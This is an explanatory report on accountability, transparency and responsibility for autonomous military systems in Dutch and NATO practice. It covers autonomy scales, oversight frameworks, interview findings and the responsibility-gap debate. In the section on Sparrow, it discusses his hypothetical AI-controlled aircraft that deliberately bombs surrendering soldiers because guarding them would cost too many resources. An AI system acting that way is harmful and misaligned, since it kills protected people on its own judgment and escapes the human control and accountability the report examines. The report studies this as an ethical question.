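# Accountability and transparency for autonomous military systems in NATO and the Netherlands

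## Autonomous military systems and the bodies that govern them

Autonomous military systems are machines and software that perform part of a military task without a person directing each step. Some carry no weapon, such as a supply vehicle that finds its own route. Others search for targets and attack them. The simplest systems are old. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radar) among the weapons that meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Software can now take on more of the work, and armies are buying more unmanned machines.

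Accountability for autonomous military systems requires that some person or state answer for what they do, and transparency requires that those entitled to an answer be able to find out what happened. In September 2026 the defence committee of the Dutch House of Representatives asked the cabinet how it handles the risks, including legal ones, of developing, buying and using unmanned systems. The cabinet replied on 15 October in a letter from the Dutch defence ministry (Ministerie van Defensie), *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026).

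### What is autonomous about an autonomous weapon

A machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A drone may fly a route by itself while a soldier picks every target. A naval gun depends on its ship to move, but it may find and shoot at a missile without anyone pulling the trigger. For weapons, the most important functions are searching for targets, selecting one and attacking it.

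Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view, and find it in the work of the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In 2026 the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, adding that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think even that definition is too broad, because a system meant only to destroy equipment can kill people when the debris falls on a town.

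The standard view does not require artificial intelligence, so a landmine qualifies. Narrower definitions can be convenient. For some years, the British defence ministry used "autonomous" only for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

A second set of terms describes a person's role in the system's decision cycle. In this cycle, the system observes its surroundings through sensors, updates its picture of them, compares the possible actions, picks one, carries it out and starts again. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack. A person *on* the loop watches and can stop an attack. A person *outside* the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is active.

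In 2015, two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV), used a version of these phrases. They dropped them in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the English text of their joint 2021 advice, because the phrases had not brought any clarity to international talks. They instead adopted a five-level scale that Noel Sharkey devised and Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed further. The older phrases still map onto this scale fairly well.

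| Level | What the weapon does | What the person does | Older phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Carries out commands | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| II | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| III | Selects targets | Must approve them before the attack | In the loop |
| IV | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can override or abort | On the loop |
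| V | Selects and attacks on goals set at planning or activation | Nothing further | Outside the loop |

### The Dutch line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous

The AIV and CAVV define an autonomous weapon system as one that, without human intervention, "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria". A human first decides to deploy the weapon, but the attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". This last condition makes the Dutch definition narrower than the American one. Read strictly, it excludes a weapon that an operator can stop after launch, even if that weapon meets the American definition.

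In practice, AIV and CAVV use the term more loosely and mainly distinguish semi-autonomous systems, which keep meaningful human control, from fully autonomous systems, which lack it. Meaningful human control roughly means that a person has enough control to make an informed decision about the weapon's use and to answer for it. Level V is fully autonomous, and the other levels can be semi-autonomous. The two bodies hold that nobody can lawfully use a fully autonomous weapon, because it cannot apply the laws of war by itself, and they urge the government to seek an explicit ban. They want the Netherlands to regulate semi-autonomous weapons and also to invest in them.

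Their examples fit the line less well than the scale does. They explain "semi-autonomous" with a category from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry, which covers weapons that cannot rewrite their own criteria for attack and cannot start using lethal force without human intervention. Their examples include the Israeli Harpy, a munition that independently detects radars and dives on them without anyone approving the individual target. The Harpy looks like level V on the five-level scale, but it counts as semi-autonomous on the first half of the French test because its criteria are fixed.

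One test of autonomy is whether the machine can change its own rules, and another is whether a person can still stop it. A munition with fixed criteria that nobody can recall is less autonomous by the first test and more autonomous by the second. The second test seems the better guide to accountability, since it concerns what a person was able to do. Either way, whether a system is "semi-autonomous" depends partly on a judgment about the quality of human control and cannot be decided from the engineering alone.

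### Software that proposes

An AI decision-support system sorts data and proposes targets or actions, while a person formally decides. It resembles level II of the scale, except that the software runs in a headquarters and the weapon may be an ordinary howitzer. Definitions of autonomous weapons therefore don't cover it, although an officer who accepts a wrong proposal can cause as many deaths as an autonomous weapon that selects the wrong target.

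The Dutch forces already use such systems. In Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament of 29 June, State Secretary Derk Boswijk called them the backbone of every mission and acknowledged that one American company, Palantir, dominates the market. He set out two tracks. The ministry is working towards a European system whose basis should be operational by mid-2028, and until then it keeps Palantir's software under three safeguards:

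- Only Palantir staff with Dutch nationality and security clearance may enter the network.
- The data stay under Dutch control, in a private cloud inside the Netherlands.
- Palantir staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as usage statistics and records of where data came from.

These measures address dependence on a foreign supplier, the subject of the letter, but they do not protect against a proposal that is wrong.

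### How an attack comes about

NATO's doctrine for joint targeting divides the work into six phases, and each has its own decision-makers.

1. The commander states what the operation should achieve and sets limits on what units may attack.
2. Staff develop targets: they identify objects or people whose loss would serve that aim and check the intelligence and legal status of each.
3. Analysts match targets to available weapons and estimate the effects, including the likely harm to civilians.
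4. The commander decides which targets to attack and assigns them to units.
5. The unit plans and carries out the mission. It finds the target, fixes its position, tracks it, checks that an attack is still lawful, and fires or holds fire.
6. Staff assess the result, which feeds into the next round.

All this can take days for a bridge, but the fifth phase shrinks to minutes for a mobile missile launcher that may drive off at any moment.

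Decision-support software is used mainly in the second and third phases. An autonomous weapon takes over during the fifth, which changes what the commander has approved. At launch, the commander has agreed to a description of a target, an area and a period of time. The weapon's software determines only later which particular object fits that description, and engineers may have finished that software years before the operation.

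Throughout the process, the attacker must follow three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which the Netherlands is a party, sets out these rules.

- Distinction: attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects.
- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
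- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

It seems a sensor could partly handle distinction. Proportionality is harder to delegate, because the military value of a launcher, for example, depends on the state of the rest of the campaign at the time. The advisory bodies base their case against fully autonomous weapons on this difficulty. A defender of such weapons would reply that the commander can judge proportionality beforehand, by choosing an area and a time in which hardly any civilians will be present. How well that reply holds up depends on how large the area is and how long the weapon searches.

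### What the Dutch forces use, and what they plan

The most autonomous weapons in Dutch service are among the oldest. Goalkeeper, a radar-guided gun that the navy has carried since the 1980s, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire automatically, because a crew would react too late. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode, supervised by operators who can intervene. Both systems operate at around level IV in automatic mode. Mistakes are rare because they defend a small space against targets that are easy to distinguish from other objects, but they can still happen. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

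The newer machines look more like robots but are less autonomous. The MQ-9 Reaper is a large drone that crews fly from the ground. AIV and CAVV complain that people often mislabel it a fully autonomous "killer robot", although humans can adjust what it does at any time. In a June 2026 post reproduced in GeenStijl's *Nieuw defensiewoord* (2026), the defence minister described Reapers as unmanned reconnaissance aircraft and wrote that the Netherlands was making them available because European allies were taking over certain military capabilities from the United States. THeMIS is a small tracked vehicle from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. The Dutch army tried out armed versions in Lithuania in 2022, with soldiers controlling them remotely.

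The government now wants far more of this equipment, as set out in the Defensienota 2026, the defence white paper that Minister Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and State Secretary Boswijk sent to parliament on 29 June. In the covering letter, Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), they call Russia the largest direct threat and make readiness for a large-scale conflict alongside NATO allies the first of four goals. They aim to achieve more than half of the forces' "operational effects" with the help of unmanned systems within five years, according to NL Times' *Dutch military to expand drone warfare across all forces* (2026). The navy is to get simple vessels with little or no crew, and the army a layered mix of drones, counter-drone weapons and electronic warfare. The plan keeps crewed weapons and includes extra F-35 fighters, according to Nieuws.nl's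 *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026), which quotes the ministers calling the aim for unmanned systems an "ambition".

It is unclear how anyone would check whether that ambition has been met. De Wijk (2026), in *The Ministry of Defence's memorandum is particularly vague*, interprets operational effects as the means by which the forces engage the enemy, and criticises the white paper for giving only broad direction. The phrase "with the help of" is also ambiguous. If a drone spots a target for a crewed howitzer, it has helped, so a generous count could include the whole strike in the unmanned half.

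Money followed within days. On 2 July, in another letter, Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), the ministers announced:

- a programme for long-range unmanned weapons, running from 2027 to 2031 with a budget of over 150 million euros, and a new army unit to test and use them;
- talks with Dutch companies on unmanned ground vehicles;
- a partnership with the Dutch company Intelic on software for using drones on the battlefield.

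The way the ministry buys drones has also changed. It will specify the operational effect it needs instead of a particular product, and companies will keep developing their products during the contract. The drones a unit flies in 2029 may therefore run different software from those it received in 2027.

An unmanned system has no one on board, but either a person or the system itself may select the target. For example, a boat that a sailor steers from shore is unmanned and is at level I. The July letter covers budgets, partners and timetables, but does not state how autonomous the new weapons will be.

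### Who sets the rules and who answers

NATO owns very few weapons. Its members agree by consensus on common doctrine and technical standards so that their forces can fight together, and since 2021 they have shared six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. The alliance also influences what members buy. Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal* reports that the Dutch ministers base the build-up of their forces on NATO requirements.

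Each country still answers for what its own forces do. A country that places a unit under a NATO commander hands over control for the mission, but keeps full command and the power to discipline and prosecute its own soldiers. AIV and CAVV point out that, under general international law, a state can bear responsibility for the unlawful actions of autonomous weapons it uses. A Dutch operator in a multinational brigade may therefore act on a foreign officer's order while the Dutch state still answers for the Dutch part in the operation.

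Within the Netherlands the work falls to these bodies:

- The Ministry of Defence buys the systems and runs the armed forces, and its minister answers to parliament.
- The House of Representatives questions the minister, largely through its defence committee.
- The AIV advises the government and parliament on foreign affairs and defence.
- The CAVV advises them on public international law.
- The AIRCW, a committee on international law and conventional weapons, reviews new weapons for the minister.
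- The Netherlands Court of Audit examines whether ministries spend public money lawfully and well.
- The Royal Marechaussee, the military police, investigates suspected offences by soldiers.
- The Public Prosecution Service decides whether to prosecute them, and military judges at the court in Arnhem try the cases.
- The civil courts hear claims for damages against the Dutch state.

### The truck case

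In the truck case, a hypothetical strike, a Dutch unit serving in a NATO brigade launches a munition that searches an area of 5 by 5 kilometres for 30 minutes, looking for missile launchers. A foreign supplier built the classifier, the software that sorts objects in the camera images by type. The classifier wrongly classifies a civilian truck as a launcher. The operator has ten seconds to veto the attack but does not do so, and four civilians die.

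The munition is at level IV because it selects and attacks targets while a person can abort the attack. It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system under the American definition, but not an autonomous weapon system under the strictly worded definition of the AIV and CAVV, because the operator could have stopped the attack. Whether it is semi-autonomous in their sense depends on whether ten seconds is enough for meaningful control.

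The commander approved a type of target, an area of 25 square kilometres and a period of half an hour, but nobody chose this particular truck. The rule of distinction protected the truck as a civilian object, but whether anyone broke that rule depends on what each person knew and could have checked. The case leaves open what the operator's screen showed, why the ten seconds passed without a veto, how many civilians the unit expected on those roads, and whether the supplier had ever tested its classifier on trucks of this kind.

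## What accountability and transparency mean

In political debate, people mostly use "accountable" as praise, for instance for a minister they find open, fair and responsive. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can call another to account. People may disagree about whether an army has the virtue, but they can more easily check whether it has the mechanism by asking who must answer, to whom, and what consequences may follow.

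### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the accountability mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an agency (Bovens, 2005). The forum can also be a person or an agency, or something less tangible, such as the general public or, for a devout Christian, God.

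Giving account has three phases:

1. Information: the actor tells the forum what it did, how it went about it and what came of it. After a failure, the actor usually adds a justification.
2. Debate: the forum asks questions and tests the answers.
3. Judgement: the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and consequences may follow.

In the truck case, the operator might report that the munition hit a launcher. The commander would then look at the images, ask why the operator let the ten seconds pass, and clear, retrain or punish the operator. The process can break down at any point. If nobody reads the report, the process stops at the information stage. If the recordings are gone, the debate has to rely on the operator's word. A commander who clears the operator after proper questioning has still held the operator to account, since Bovens requires only that consequences be possible.

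The actor who answers for an attack has to be a person or an organisation. A munition can store data about its flight, but it cannot justify an attack or be meaningfully punished.

### Blame, liability, control and openness

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a Delft dissertation that the Dutch army supported, draws on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel to distinguish accountability from moral responsibility. A person can be blamed only if they were capable of acting responsibly, contributed to the outcome by an act or omission, and did something wrong. To be held accountable, they need only owe an explanation, and a good explanation may show that nobody did anything wrong.

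Liability is legal responsibility and has its own conditions of proof. Control here means the power to direct or stop the weapon. Bovens counts accountability as one form of control over people. Verdiesen reports Bovens's point that orders and regulations also control people, but without giving them any occasion to explain themselves. Transparency means that information is available to those who need it. Small changes to the truck case produce situations in which only one of these five concepts is present.

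| Present on its own | Version of the truck case |
|---|---|
| Accountability | The enemy jammed the radio link, so the operator could not have stopped the attack and broke no rule. A board of inquiry still makes the operator explain the ten seconds, although the explosion destroyed the recordings the board needs. |
| Moral responsibility | An engineer at the supplier noticed that the classifier confuses trucks with launchers and kept quiet. No law obliged her to speak, she had no power over the munition, and nobody ever finds out. |
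| Liability | The supplier tested its classifier with care, but its contract makes it pay for any misclassification. It pays, and nobody asks for an explanation or receives one. |
| Control | The operator can abort at any moment, but the munition finds no target and comes down in an empty field. Nobody has anything to explain or pay for, and nobody outside the unit hears of the flight. |
| Transparency | Before any strike, the supplier publishes the classifier's error rates. Anyone can read them, but nobody has to answer questions about them. |

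Many scholars warn that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", but Verdiesen observes that most of them are writing about blame or criminal liability, and so about the difficulty of finding a culprit. Even if an army cannot find a culprit for the four deaths in the truck, it can still make the commander explain why the unit used this munition on those roads. That explanation would not satisfy someone who thinks the deaths call for punishment, but it could prevent similar deaths.

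### Who could call someone to account for the truck

Bovens classifies accountability by the kind of forum to which it is owed. Political accountability is owed to elected representatives, legal accountability to courts, administrative accountability to auditors and ombudsmen, professional accountability to the supervisors of a profession, and social accountability to interest groups and the public. A soldier's commander is also a forum, so at least six forums could take up the truck case.

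| Forum | Who answers to it | What it needs to know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The operator and the unit | What the screen showed and when, and whether the operator followed orders and training | Retrain, discipline, stop using the munition |
| Public prosecutor | The operator, the commander and perhaps others | What each person knew, intended and could have checked, with evidence fit for a criminal trial | Drop the case or prosecute |
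| Civil court | The Dutch state | Whether the state acted unlawfully, whether that caused the deaths, and what the relatives lost | Order compensation |
| Parliament | The minister | How many civilians died, why the ministry chose this weapon, and when the minister knew | Demand changes, withdraw confidence |
| Court of Audit | The ministry | What the ministry paid for, which tests it required, and whether the munition performed as promised | Publish findings and recommendations |
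| Public | The ministry and the supplier | What happened, who died and what will change, in plain words | Protest, and vote at the next election |

The operator answers to the commander, but the commander approved the type of target, the area and the half hour, and must answer to others for that decision. A commander who examines the operator's ten seconds therefore has an interest in finding fault with the operator's actions rather than the order. In a NATO brigade, the commander may be a foreign officer, who can question a Dutch operator but cannot punish one, because the Netherlands keeps disciplinary power over its troops.

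The public is the weakest of the six forums. Bovens doubts that social accountability is accountability in the full sense, because the public has no formal way to judge or sanction. For the same reason, Verdiesen leaves the public out of her list of forums whose verdicts should feed back into the use of autonomous weapons. But the public includes the families of the dead, who cannot bring a claim before the civil court unless they learn which country fired the munition.

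### Transparent to whom

These forums need different information about the same fact, such as how often the classifier mistakes a truck for a launcher. The commander needs that figure before launch to choose an area with few trucks. The operator has ten seconds, too little time to use a percentage, and needs a clear image and a warning when the classifier is unsure. The prosecutor needs to know who had seen the figure before the attack, and the Court of Audit needs to know whether the contract required anyone to measure it. If the ministry published the figure, the enemy could learn to disguise launchers as trucks.

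A claim that a system is transparent is therefore incomplete without a specified audience. The munition could be transparent to the prosecutor but closed to the public for good reasons. The public could also receive a brochure about it while the prosecutor has no usable records. Secrecy can weaken even a forum that has all the information, because members of parliament know more after a confidential briefing but can debate less of it in public.

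Access also does little for an audience that cannot understand what it receives. In 2017, Verdiesen translated accountability into design requirements for an autonomous weapon. The weapon should display its decision tree, the variables it weighed and its sensor images, and present its algorithm in a form people can read. An independent body, such as a war crimes tribunal, should be able to download the changes the software made to itself through learning. The sensor images seem the most useful of these, because an officer, a judge and a relative can all recognise a truck in a picture. The decision tree is harder to provide, because modern image classifiers are usually neural networks, which do not contain one.

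### Verdiesen's framework

Verdiesen's Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is meant to show whether anyone can give or demand an account at each stage of a weapon's use. It is a grid with three layers and three periods. She adopts the AIV and CAVV's strict definition of an autonomous weapon, under which no operator can stop an attack after launch, so she looks at the institutions around the weapon.

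The technical layer covers the weapon, the instructions it receives, its sensors and its effects. The socio-technical layer covers the people who use it, and whether they understand its limits, can follow what it is doing and can explain afterwards what it did. The governance layer consists of the institutions that authorise and review its use. Each layer has three cells, for before, during and after deployment, making nine in total. Verdiesen then filled the grid with the instruments that the Dutch forces already use for ordinary weapons.

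| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who clears aircraft to release weapons | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status, a setting for how freely a weapon may fire | Guidance of the missile, if it has any | Battle damage assessment |

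The cells depend on one another. Before a mission, the mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which in turn limit the weapon's settings. Afterwards, information passes upwards from analysts, who assess the damage, to the commander, who uses their assessment in the after-action report. These reports should feed into the evaluation that parliament receives, which mentions the rules of engagement and how often the forces used weapons. The evaluation's lessons often do not reach the next mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the Netherlands evaluates the mission. Verdiesen recommends using these lessons in later mandates.

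The same three layers give her three kinds of accountability gap:

- A technical gap arises if nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions, so that operators cannot give a meaningful account.
- A socio-technical gap arises if an expert could interpret the machine's behaviour but the operators lack the skill, the knowledge or the motivation.
- A governance gap arises if the operators could explain themselves but no institution makes them do so.

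Verdiesen applies the grid to a fully autonomous weapon and finds gaps in the middle column. In the socio-technical layer, the operator cannot control the particular actions the weapon takes to reach its goal. She leaves open how effectively anyone can supervise, at such speed, weapons that an operator can still stop, like the munition in the truck case. In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors the weapon while it is in use. The targeting process is in that cell, but the armed forces run it themselves. She argues that the lack of independent monitoring also weakens the last column, because a forum that later hears the operator's account cannot independently confirm it.

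She argues convincingly for independent evidence, but less convincingly for live monitoring. A forum in Bovens's sense judges afterwards. An outside observer of the truck strike would have had the same ten seconds as the operator, and a recording that nobody could alter would serve the prosecutor just as well as a live observer. Live monitoring would be more useful over a campaign of many strikes, where an observer might notice a problem with the classifier after the third burnt-out truck.

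### The drone simulation

To fill the gaps, Verdiesen used the Glass Box approach, which Aler Tubella and colleagues published in 2019. In its interpretation stage, the people involved translate a value such as safety into norms, and the norms into requirements that someone can check from the outside. In its observation stage, they test whether the system meets each requirement. They do not need access to the software, which manufacturers often keep secret and most users could not read. Verdiesen adds a review stage, in which a forum judges the result and passes its lessons on to the next mission. She applies the norms to the operators as well as to the machine.

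Verdiesen tested this in a computer simulation of a surveillance drone. She chose an unarmed drone because some of the researchers involved were uncomfortable working on a weapon. The drone had to obey three rules: stay inside the area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid an area with an electronic-warfare threat. She modelled the procedures around the flight as Coloured Petri Nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move from one state to the next as events occur.

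The planning model runs as follows:

1. Staff check whether they have a map and whether the weather allows a flight. If the map is missing they request one, and in bad weather they replan the mission.
2. They check whether they know the boundaries for each of the three rules, and request any that are missing.
3. They calculate the flight path and submit the mission for approval. If they do not get it, they must first resolve the reason.
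4. They request a drone and fly the mission, after which the drone returns to the pool.

After the flight, staff manually check it against the three rules and, in parallel, compare it with the planned path. Both results go into a debrief report, which also notes any violation as a lesson for the next mission.

Verdiesen concludes that users can set criteria before a flight and check them afterwards without understanding how the drone works internally. Her simulation, which she calls a toy example, supports no more than that. She describes two ways to evaluate it but carried out neither. Software could calculate every state the model can reach and look for faults, or military drone experts could compare the model with real procedures. She also writes that she lacked the time to validate the framework, although she showed it to academic, military and industry experts and revised it after their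 comments. She therefore did not measure how many violations the procedure would catch or whether it would improve anyone's account.

The simulation also does not fill the gaps that prompted it. Verdiesen assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone in flight, so the model contains no monitoring or intervention between take-off and landing. When she maps the scenario onto her grid, she treats the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. This does not fit Bovens's definition, because a drone cannot justify its route. The officer who approved the flight would fit the role of actor better.

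In the truck case, the munition stayed inside its 25 square kilometres and within its half hour. It would pass a check modelled on Verdiesen's three rules, even though four civilians died. One could add the rule "attack only launchers", but to test it an observer would have to know what the object was, which the flight path doesn't show.

### The Radboud interviews

A year after Verdiesen's dissertation, Schipper (2025) applied the framework to the Dutch army in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis at Radboud University. Schipper analysed three policy documents, from the Dutch parliament, NATO, and the AIV and CAVV, and interviewed eleven people in April and May 2025: two policymakers from the defence ministry, two legal advisers, four commanders involved in innovation, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. Schipper took the main interview topics and the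 first transcript codes from the framework's layers, and added codes as new themes came up.

The interviewees described a well-developed system for human decisions. A commander writes an after-action report on every engagement, and sometimes a battle damage assessment follows hours or days later. An officer of the Marechaussee forwards reports of weapon use to the Public Prosecution Service. If there is a suspicion of criminal conduct, the ministry has to stop its own inquiry and leave the case to the prosecutor. Otherwise the ministry can investigate internally, and one interviewee distinguished four possible outcomes:

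- The investigators cannot establish that any civilians came to harm, and the matter ends there.
- Civilians came to harm but the unit followed all procedures and the attack was lawful. The ministry may then choose to pay compensation.
- The attack should not have taken place, for example because the unit misidentified the target, but nobody intended a crime. The ministry may change its procedures.
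- The attack was deliberate or clearly disproportionate, and the prosecutor takes over.

The truck strike would probably fall into the third group. The interviewee explains that group by what investigators know afterwards, but proportionality depends on what the attackers expected at the time, so the label is of little use in judging guilt.

The system depends on honest reports, but interviewees doubted that it always gets them. One said that soldiers may feel that "reporting truthfully means turning in a comrade". Another recalled Hawija, the Iraqi town where a Dutch air strike killed dozens of civilians in 2015. The first report gave the collateral damage as "none", when "unknown" would have been accurate. No autonomous weapon was involved. The information phase failed with that first report, and a more transparent machine would not by itself have changed what people wrote.

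For autonomous weapons, Schipper confirms the gaps that Verdiesen identified in the deployment phase and finds another weakness in the technical layer before deployment. The army can instruct a system to attack only above a certain confidence score, but the interviewees could not say how a score of 0.95 relates to the real risk of hitting the wrong object. The score may also become meaningless when the system encounters terrain or vehicles that were absent from its training data. This uncertainty affects the whole grid, because lawyers approve a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict and commanders rely on that approval. Investigators may later lack the records to reconstruct the attack, because the munition has exploded or the supplier owns the data.

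Schipper also tests the Glass Box idea against the army's needs and reaches a more precise conclusion than the drone simulation allowed. Outside observation works for rules about visible behaviour, such as staying within a boundary or breaking off an attack when confidence drops. It is not enough by itself for distinction and proportionality, because compliance with those rules depends on how reliably the weapon recognises what its sensors detect. The army can establish that only through extensive testing beforehand. Schipper concludes that the framework helps locate gaps but does not prescribe how to fill them. The remedies in the thesis include continuous testing under realistic conditions and army ownership of the data.

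This is weak evidence for judging the framework. Schipper studied a single army, had no access to classified material, and acknowledges that interviewees may have presented their organisation favourably. The weapons were not yet operational there, so most answers concern plans and expectations. Schipper argues that a narrow question and knowledgeable participants require fewer interviews. That is reasonable for identifying problems, but eleven people, only two of them legal advisers, cannot show how common a problem is. The interview questions also came from the framework, which made the answers more likely to fit its categories. The participants include nobody from the Marechaussee, the Public Prosecution Service, parliament or the Court of Audit, so the findings come almost entirely from people who give account rather than those who receive it.

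## Who can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does wrong

If a soldier shoots a civilian, investigators have someone to question. If a munition picks out a truck by itself, the operator can answer that the software chose the target, the commander that nobody could have foreseen the choice, and the programmer that the army decided where to use it. When all these excuses are good ones, there is a responsibility gap: a system has caused wrongful harm and no person fairly bears responsibility for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, coined the term for learning machines in general, from lifts to toy dogs. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued on similar grounds that armies should not use autonomous weapons. His argument has three premises:

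1. In a just war, someone must be responsible for the deaths, and above all for the deaths of civilians.
2. The machine cannot be responsible.
3. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the people who programmed it or sent it out.

If all three hold, some weapons will cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, and using them is wrong.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and acts for a reason, for instance that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a prosecutor should charge when there is no pilot. The truck strike is a simpler failure, in which the munition misclassified an object and had no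 motive.

### Must someone be responsible for every death?

Sparrow gives several arguments for the first premise. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". Relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and the reasons for it. The rules of war also apply to people, so prosecutors cannot enforce them if they cannot find the person who broke them.

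Yet many deaths in war are nobody's fault, such as those caused by a shell with a hidden defect. Matthias accepts that accidents with civilian machines can also be nobody's fault. In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute delay on every signal, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost, as it does elsewhere through taxes and insurance. One could treat the truck strike the same way and compensate the families.

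Sparrow replies that he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, not to isolated accidents. He compares such weapons to anti-personnel mines, whose users leave it to chance who dies. This reply saves the premise but narrows it, since a munition that rarely errs, and whose errors investigators can usually trace to somebody's carelessness, would pass Sparrow's test. Whether a particular weapon passes is a question of fact. His point about relatives can also be largely met without a culprit, because a state that explains who decided what, and why, has given them most of the answer they are owed.

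### Can the machine be responsible?

Sparrow argues that someone is morally responsible only if others could sensibly blame or punish them, and he assumes that punishment must make the punished party suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but in his view none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us, and we would feel remorse if we found it was innocent. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots and credits Sparrow with its fullest version.

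The second premise looks secure for any weapon now in use, even if a critic rejects the link between punishment and suffering. The critic could compare retraining a classifier after an error to fining a company, which feels nothing but changes its behaviour. A fine works, however, because it reaches directors and shareholders who can act differently next time. Retraining repairs the classifier, and calling the repair a punishment adds nothing for the relatives. The legal position is the same. AIV and CAVV observe that an autonomous system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, "at least for the time being".

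### Can the people behind it be responsible?

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Matthias holds that a person is responsible only if they have sufficient control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from maker to user. It specifies what the machine will do, and a user who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. For example, the owner is to blame if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

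A learning machine upsets this division because nobody can write a complete manual for it. Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control:

- In conventional software, a programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct each error.
- In a rule-based expert system, the programmer no longer determines the order of the steps but can still read and correct the stored rules.
- In a neural network, the knowledge lies in a mass of numerical weights. The maker can test how the network behaves but cannot read what it has learned.
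- In reinforcement learning, the system goes on learning by trial and error while in use, so errors are part of its design.
- In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program itself.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it cannot predict any single journey.

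Sparrow applies the same reasoning to weapons. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. They have an excuse if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and a stronger one if the weapon has learned from experience, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. That seems to leave the commander, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because they accepted that risk in giving the order. But Sparrow thinks the comparison weakens as weapons choose more of their own targets. He likens such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control but not mature enough to be responsible for their actions. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for what these weapons do, even though holding nobody responsible would wrong the people they kill.

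One answer is that commanders control whether to use the weapon at all, so an officer who cannot predict what a munition will do can decide not to use it. Matthias grants something similar in a footnote, where he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky product without adequate warnings. A defender of the responsibility gap would reply that taking a risk is a different wrong from causing a particular death, and that taking a reasonable risk is not wrong. That is true, but it makes the gap the same problem that ordinary accidents already raise.

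*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that Sparrow's case presupposes something incoherent and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. There is a tension in Sparrow's picture, because his machine has to make decisions real enough to relieve humans of responsibility while lacking whatever would make those decisions its own. Sparrow answers that children occupy this middle ground. The comparison is weaker for a munition, because children have purposes that their commander did not give them.

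In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept that someone must be responsible and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Consent removes much of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, but it does not make the volunteer guilty. A family that wants the wrongdoer punished would see someone else punished instead. The proposal works better for accountability than for blame, and is similar to a minister answering to parliament for errors made far down the hierarchy.

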